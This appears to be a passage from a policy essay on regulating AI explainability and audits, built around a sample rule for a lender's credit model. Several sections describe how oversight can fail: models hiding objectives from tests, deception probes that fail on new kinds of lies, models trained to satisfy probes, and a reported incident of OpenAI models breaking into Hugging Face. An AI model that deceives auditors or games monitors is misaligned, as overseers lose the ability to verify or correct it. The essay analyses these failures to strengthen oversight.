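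Penalties seem to make companies publish something. AIAL noticed many new summaries as the EU's power to impose fines took effect, and the safety frameworks grew as their deadlines approached. But a penalty has to outweigh what the company risks by being honest. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that a developer that ignores California's training-data disclosure law would probably face up to $2,500 per violation, while one that obeys might give copyright owners the evidence they need to sue. New York's employers have a similar reason to stay silent. A larger fine would help. A promise that regulators won't use a disclosure against the company that made it might also help, but it would protect companies at the expense of the people they had harmed.

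Companies also seem to disclose more when they want to please the reader. In the 2025 index, the four companies that sell their models mainly to other businesses averaged 68, more than twice the average for companies that sell to both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask for more because they take on some of the model's risks. The sample is tiny, and one of the four, Amazon, scored only 39. The explanation is still plausible, but demand from business customers gives suppliers no reason to inform a refused loan applicant.

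The most direct evidence supports inspection. The Comptroller's team found many more possible problems than the city did among the same 32 companies, and the auditors in Gujarat reported more truthfully when they knew that someone might repeat their measurements. New York City's oversight of its own AI use has the same weakness, because the city has relied on its agencies to report which systems they use, according to City & State (2026). An inspector who reads only what an agency or company chooses to submit will miss the systems it leaves out.

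## How a requirement could be drafted now and tightened later

Inspectors can enforce a rule only if its drafters have decided what would count as proof of compliance. *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-week experiment in drafting an explainability rule while deciding what evidence would show compliance. An undergraduate who studied sociology and health policy wrote new drafts each week for seven weeks. A computer science undergraduate then tried to comply, using models that predicted outcomes such as sepsis or loan defaults. She often also built a deliberately bad model or explanation that still met the draft's requirements as written. A doctoral student and a professor advised each of them, and the whole team discussed the results before the next draft.

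The first drafts required developers of medical AI to disclose any use of protected characteristics, such as race. They also required each output to come with a plain-language account of the tool's "step-by-step decision-making process" and the tool's "confidence" in the output. The second week's draft required developers to justify their method of "confidence scoring", and the engineering side asked whether this meant the model's confidence in its prediction, a score from the explanation tool or the model's accuracy. The policy student tried "industry best practices" instead, but dropped that too because the field had not agreed on any. He also tried limiting explanations to three lines of 12-point type, but they became easier to understand after he removed the limit.

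The week-seven draft named a regulatory setting, a goal and two audiences. Developers had to give users a guide at an eighth-grade reading level, with examples of good use and misuse. People affected by a decision had to be told that an AI tool was involved, what it had decided and which significant personal data it had used. The draft still didn't require proof that the explanations worked.

Nahar and colleagues observed that the team in the experiment could agree on reasonable drafts within seven weeks, although it didn't settle on one policy to recommend. Early drafts were naive and borrowed from familiar rules, but constant feedback improved them. The policy student found it hard to look beyond well-publicised harms, and both sides had to spell out their unstated assumptions. Everyone could recognise a bad explanation even when they disagreed about what a good one was. Nahar and colleagues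 also observed that the rule needs a clear purpose and audience, that limits on length and language are easy to write but hard to follow, and that drafters have to discuss evidence of compliance while they write the rule.

That last observation changed what the team accepted as evidence. At first it relied on accuracy figures and SHAP charts. In week six it realised that these don't show whether a reader has understood anything, and that a developer would need to run studies with people to find out.

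Two students and a few public datasets are weak evidence on which to advise legislators, and a larger follow-up was less encouraging. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025), 194 graduate students wrote explanations for a tool that screens photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. In the first experiment, the policy's length and stated purpose made little difference. In the second, the researchers graded students on compliance, and the students met more of the requirements, but most explanations were still unsuitable for nurses and patients. The researchers judged that 88% of all the solutions would probably confuse anyone without machine-learning expertise. One student just printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels. A grade is a weaker incentive than a fine, but the result suggests that drafters should shift some effort from describing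 good explanations to designing a test that bad ones would fail.

### Proposals that need no general score

A rule can require developers to state the assumptions behind their tests. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes this for tests of dangerous abilities. A good result on such a test supports a claim that an existing model is safe only if three assumptions hold: the evaluators have considered every relevant way the model could do harm, the test tasks are a good stand-in for the dangerous ones, and the evaluators have drawn out the model's full abilities. Forecasts about future models need seven more assumptions. Developers would publish and justify their assumptions, outside experts would review them, and development would stop if the justifications were inadequate.

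Barnett and Thiergart accept that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions, especially for AI that acts autonomously, so their rule could amount to a ban on the most advanced models. The rule would be milder for the bank in the loan case, which would have to state, for example, that next year's applicants will resemble those in its tests and that the supplier won't change the model in the meantime. Someone would still have to judge whether the bank's reasons for these assumptions were good enough. But if self-employed people began to apply, the supervisor could see which assumption had failed and which test results no longer counted.

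Claims about a model's internals also rest on assumptions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims. They want researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one and explain how their conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. A rule could require a bank that relies on such a study to file the list of assumptions.

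*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, sets out eight requirements for audits of a model's internals. Experts in the relevant field, such as lending, define the property that matters. Technical auditors find the circuits (parts of the model that work together) responsible for it and validate their findings. The explanation must make sense in the field's own terms and come with an estimate of how much it covers. Auditors also verify that any correction lasts and check it for side effects. According to the paper, current methods fail two of the eight requirements. They can't find circuits automatically at scale, and they can't translate them faithfully into the field's terms with a measured coverage. Nobody could therefore comply today with a law that required a full audit of this kind.

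*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) proposes a voluntary pilot that starts with one narrow claim at a time. The paper considers ordinary tests sufficient for limits on bias, but not for a claim that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that hides one during testing produces the same results as a model without one. In the pilot, the supplier would support a claim with three kinds of evidence from inside the model. An independent body would set the minimum scores, and the verifier would publish the outcome even if the evidence failed.

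One of their minimums applies to a probe, a small model that reads another model's activations to detect something such as deception. The probe would have to score at least 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### What inspectors need to see

Casper, Ezell and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's parameters and activations, and white-box access gives a full view. Outside-the-box access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argue that explanations based on black-box access alone are often misleading. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for any audit, partly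 because its results are sure to match how the system behaves in practice.

That guarantee depends on the company's honesty. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, simulated a developer that answers an auditor's query with the model's response to a different input. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance at detecting this, however many queries they made. Access to the model's raw scores and internal layers helped considerably. When the auditor was instead testing fairness by estimating the gap between two groups' results, more queries and a larger analysis model generally reduced the error much more than access to the model's internals did.

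These two experiments used small classifiers with five inputs, so the figures may not carry over to a language model. The third trained probes on four large language models to detect lies. Access to one internal layer gave most of the benefit. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on new kinds. A probe could therefore meet Seth and Sankarapu's minimum of 0.95 on the lies it was trained on and still be unreliable on new kinds.

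Companies resist giving auditors deep access because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors work through a restricted interface or on the developer's premises, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Developers can also limit the auditors' time and number of queries. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes a precedent in which OpenAI let the evaluator Apollo Research read the hidden written reasoning of two models at a limited rate.

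Inspectors also need the right to choose their questions and publish the answers. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for the only outside investigation of how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. They had to keep to seven agreed questions, they couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what evaluators publish. Both companies had publicly supported the evaluators' editorial independence in September.

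### A sample rule for the lender

The following draft combines these proposals with parts of the six main views on what to require. The numbers are invented.

| Clause | Draft text | View it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose and audience | The lender shall give each refused applicant an explanation that helps her contest the refusal or improve a later application. In a trial of the letter, at least 40 of 50 members of the public shall be able to state the reason it gives. | Explanations to people |
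| 2. Records | For each model version, the lender shall record its tests, their results, the assumptions behind them and its reasons for accepting those assumptions. | Records of process |
| 3. Test of the explanation | If a letter states that different facts would have led to approval, the system shall recommend approval in at least 90 of 100 runs with only those facts changed. | Tested results |
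| 4. Adversarial check | Each year, a tester shall change facts that the letters leave out, including the applicant's district, and report any effect on the recommendations. | Tested results |
| 5. Fallback | If the system fails clause 3 or 4 for one kind of applicant, the lender shall use a readable scorecard for those applicants until it passes. | Demands scaled to risk; readable models |
| 6. Inspection | The lender's contract with its supplier shall let the supervisor and the tester query the version in use, examine its internals on the supplier's premises and publish what they find. | Records of process; contract terms |
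| 7. Review date | This rule expires after three years unless the supervisor renews it. | Voluntary standards first, law later |
| 8. Adopting a metric | The supervisor may add a pass mark for faithfulness once a measure meets the conditions below. | Voluntary standards first, law later |

Clause 3 avoids two of the problems with general measures of faithfulness. First, the result of a deletion test depends on what replaces the deleted fact, whereas here the bank states the replacement in its letter, such as debts of £11,000 instead of £18,000. Second, an applicant would understand what the pass mark means. If the model recommends approval in only 60 of 100 runs at £11,000, the bank can write that lower debts "might" have led to approval, but not that they "would" have.

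A system that really recommends approval 95% of the time has about a 99% chance of passing, while one that does so 85% of the time has about a 10% chance. If the true rate were 95% for each of 300 letters, three or four would still fail by chance. The supervisor should therefore act on the share of letters that fail rather than on a single failure.

For clause 8, the conditions could follow from what a legal pass mark needs:

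- the measure finds causes that researchers have planted in a model, including kinds that its designers had never seen;
- two laboratories that don't work for the supplier get nearly the same result on the same version;
- a hostile team has tried to game it, and the results are public;
- evidence connects the proposed threshold to harm to applicants, and the supervisor sets it.

The first condition is there because of the probes that did badly on new kinds of lies. If the measure uses the model's internals, it should also avoid the two failures described in *What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*.

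### Gaming the draft and repairing it

The bank's lawyers could defeat clause 3 by never stating a change. A letter that gives "your level of debt" as the reason would pass the trial with the public, and the test would never apply. The lawyers could also ask for an absurdly large change, such as tripling income, as under the first sample clause. Or they could pad the letter by telling the applicant to reduce her debts and wait until she has been in her job for 24 months, when reducing the debts would be enough. A better clause would read:

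> Every letter shall state a change to facts that the applicant can alter or dispute. The system shall recommend approval in at least 90 of 100 runs when the whole change is made, and in fewer than 50 when any one part is left out or each amount is changed by only half as much.

For a letter that names debts of £11,000 instead of £18,000, the tester would also try £14,500. If the model recommends approval in 80 of 100 runs at that level, the letter overstates how far the applicant's debts would need to fall. The padded letter fails because the model recommends approval even without the part about her job. If the model refuses people for either high debts or a new job, and she has both, the letter has to name both.

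Even with this repair, some applicants' chances may improve so gradually that no letter passes, and an officer would then have to decide without a recommendation. The bank could also choose between two true letters, one about debts and one about time in the job. The supervisor could require the bank to list each single change that works, up to four, which is about as many reasons as US refusal notices usually give.

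A letter that is accurate about debts can still leave out the effect of the district. Clause 4 doesn't stop the bank from choosing a lenient tester, so the supervisor should assign the tester and pay them from a common fund, as researchers did with pollution auditors in Gujarat. Changing only the address would miss other clues to the district, such as the shops in a bank statement, so the tester should be free to change related facts together without warning the bank.

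Suppose the tester edits the files of 1,000 refused applicants from poor districts to show addresses in richer ones, and the system now recommends approving 120 of them. When the tester reruns the unchanged files, the system recommends approving 20. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. The clause should make a gap like this a failure, because a duty only to report it would let the bank carry on as before.

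The bank or its supplier might also send the tester's queries to a better-behaved version of the model. Goyal and colleagues found in their simulation that decisions alone may not reveal the substitution. The tester could rerun 1,000 old applications on what the bank calls the same version. If the bank's log shows 200 refusals and the rerun produces 150, the supervisor has good reason to inspect the supplier's servers. Clause 2 should therefore require the bank to keep its applications, instructions and recommendations, with limits on how long it holds the personal data.

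The rule should state that no pass mark depends on what the model writes about its own reasoning, because Google's training accident suggests that penalising written reasoning can teach concealment. Inspectors could still read the reasoning for leads, and clause 2 could require the supplier to disclose whether training rewarded or penalised it.

Clause 8 carries a similar risk. Seth and Sankarapu warn that a supplier could train a model to satisfy a probe without changing how it behaves in use. A supervisor that adopts one measure as a pass mark should reserve others for spot checks and keep suppliers from training against them.

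The review date is also easy to exploit, because a bank that dislikes the rule can lobby to delay the review until the rule expires. The fix is to let the permission to use the language model expire instead of the duty, as with a temporary waiver. After three years, the lender would have to go back to a readable scorecard unless the supervisor had renewed the permission. Lenders and suppliers would then want the review to happen on time. A supervisor would have to give plenty of notice, though, or banks might not invest in systems they could lose for reasons outside their control.

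### Ways to change a rule after it is law

Legislators can authorise an executive body to change the details of a law through delegated acts. They can also include a sunset clause, which ends a rule on a set date, refer to a technical standard, or leave the details to an agency's guidance.

| Method | Usual speed | Who can stop a bad change | Best use in the sample rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act | Months to a year or more | The legislature | Adopting a metric |
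| Referenced standard | Often years | Members of the standards body, or the legislature by dropping the reference | Test methods |
| Sunset clause | A date known in advance | Whoever must renew the rule | Ending the permission to use an opaque model |
| Guidance | Weeks to months | Mostly the agency itself | Examples of good and bad letters |

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can use delegated acts to update the lists of documents that model makers must keep. The European Parliament or the Council of member governments has three months to object, and can extend that by another three. This procedure seems the best fit for clause 8, because elected politicians can block a bad metric without having to write a better one. But they could easily overlook a flaw in a technical annex, so the Commission should have to publish the evidence for each condition.

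Standards bring in more technical expertise, but late European standards have already helped delay the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. A law can refer to a particular edition of a standard, which may go out of date, or to the latest edition, which lets a private body change the law without a vote. It then matters who writes the standard. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have discussed creating a standards body for the industry. These companies know the technology better than almost anyone, but they would be writing the standards used to judge their own products.

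Guidance can be tightened or loosened fastest. In one day, the US consumer finance agency withdrew its circulars on AI and credit refusals. An agency can also leave guidance unchanged for a long time, as US bank regulators did with their 2011 text on model risk.

Some drafters use words whose meaning changes with the field. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) notes that the EU's Code of Practice refers to "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" techniques, and proposes a matching level of access for outside evaluators for each. Such words never need amending, but they can leave a company unsure what it must do today, as the computer science student found when a draft referred her to best practices that didn't exist. The paper suggests attaching a concrete list to each term and revising the list as practice changes.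 A supervisor could do the same for clause 6 by publishing each year a list of the kinds of access that inspectors may demand.
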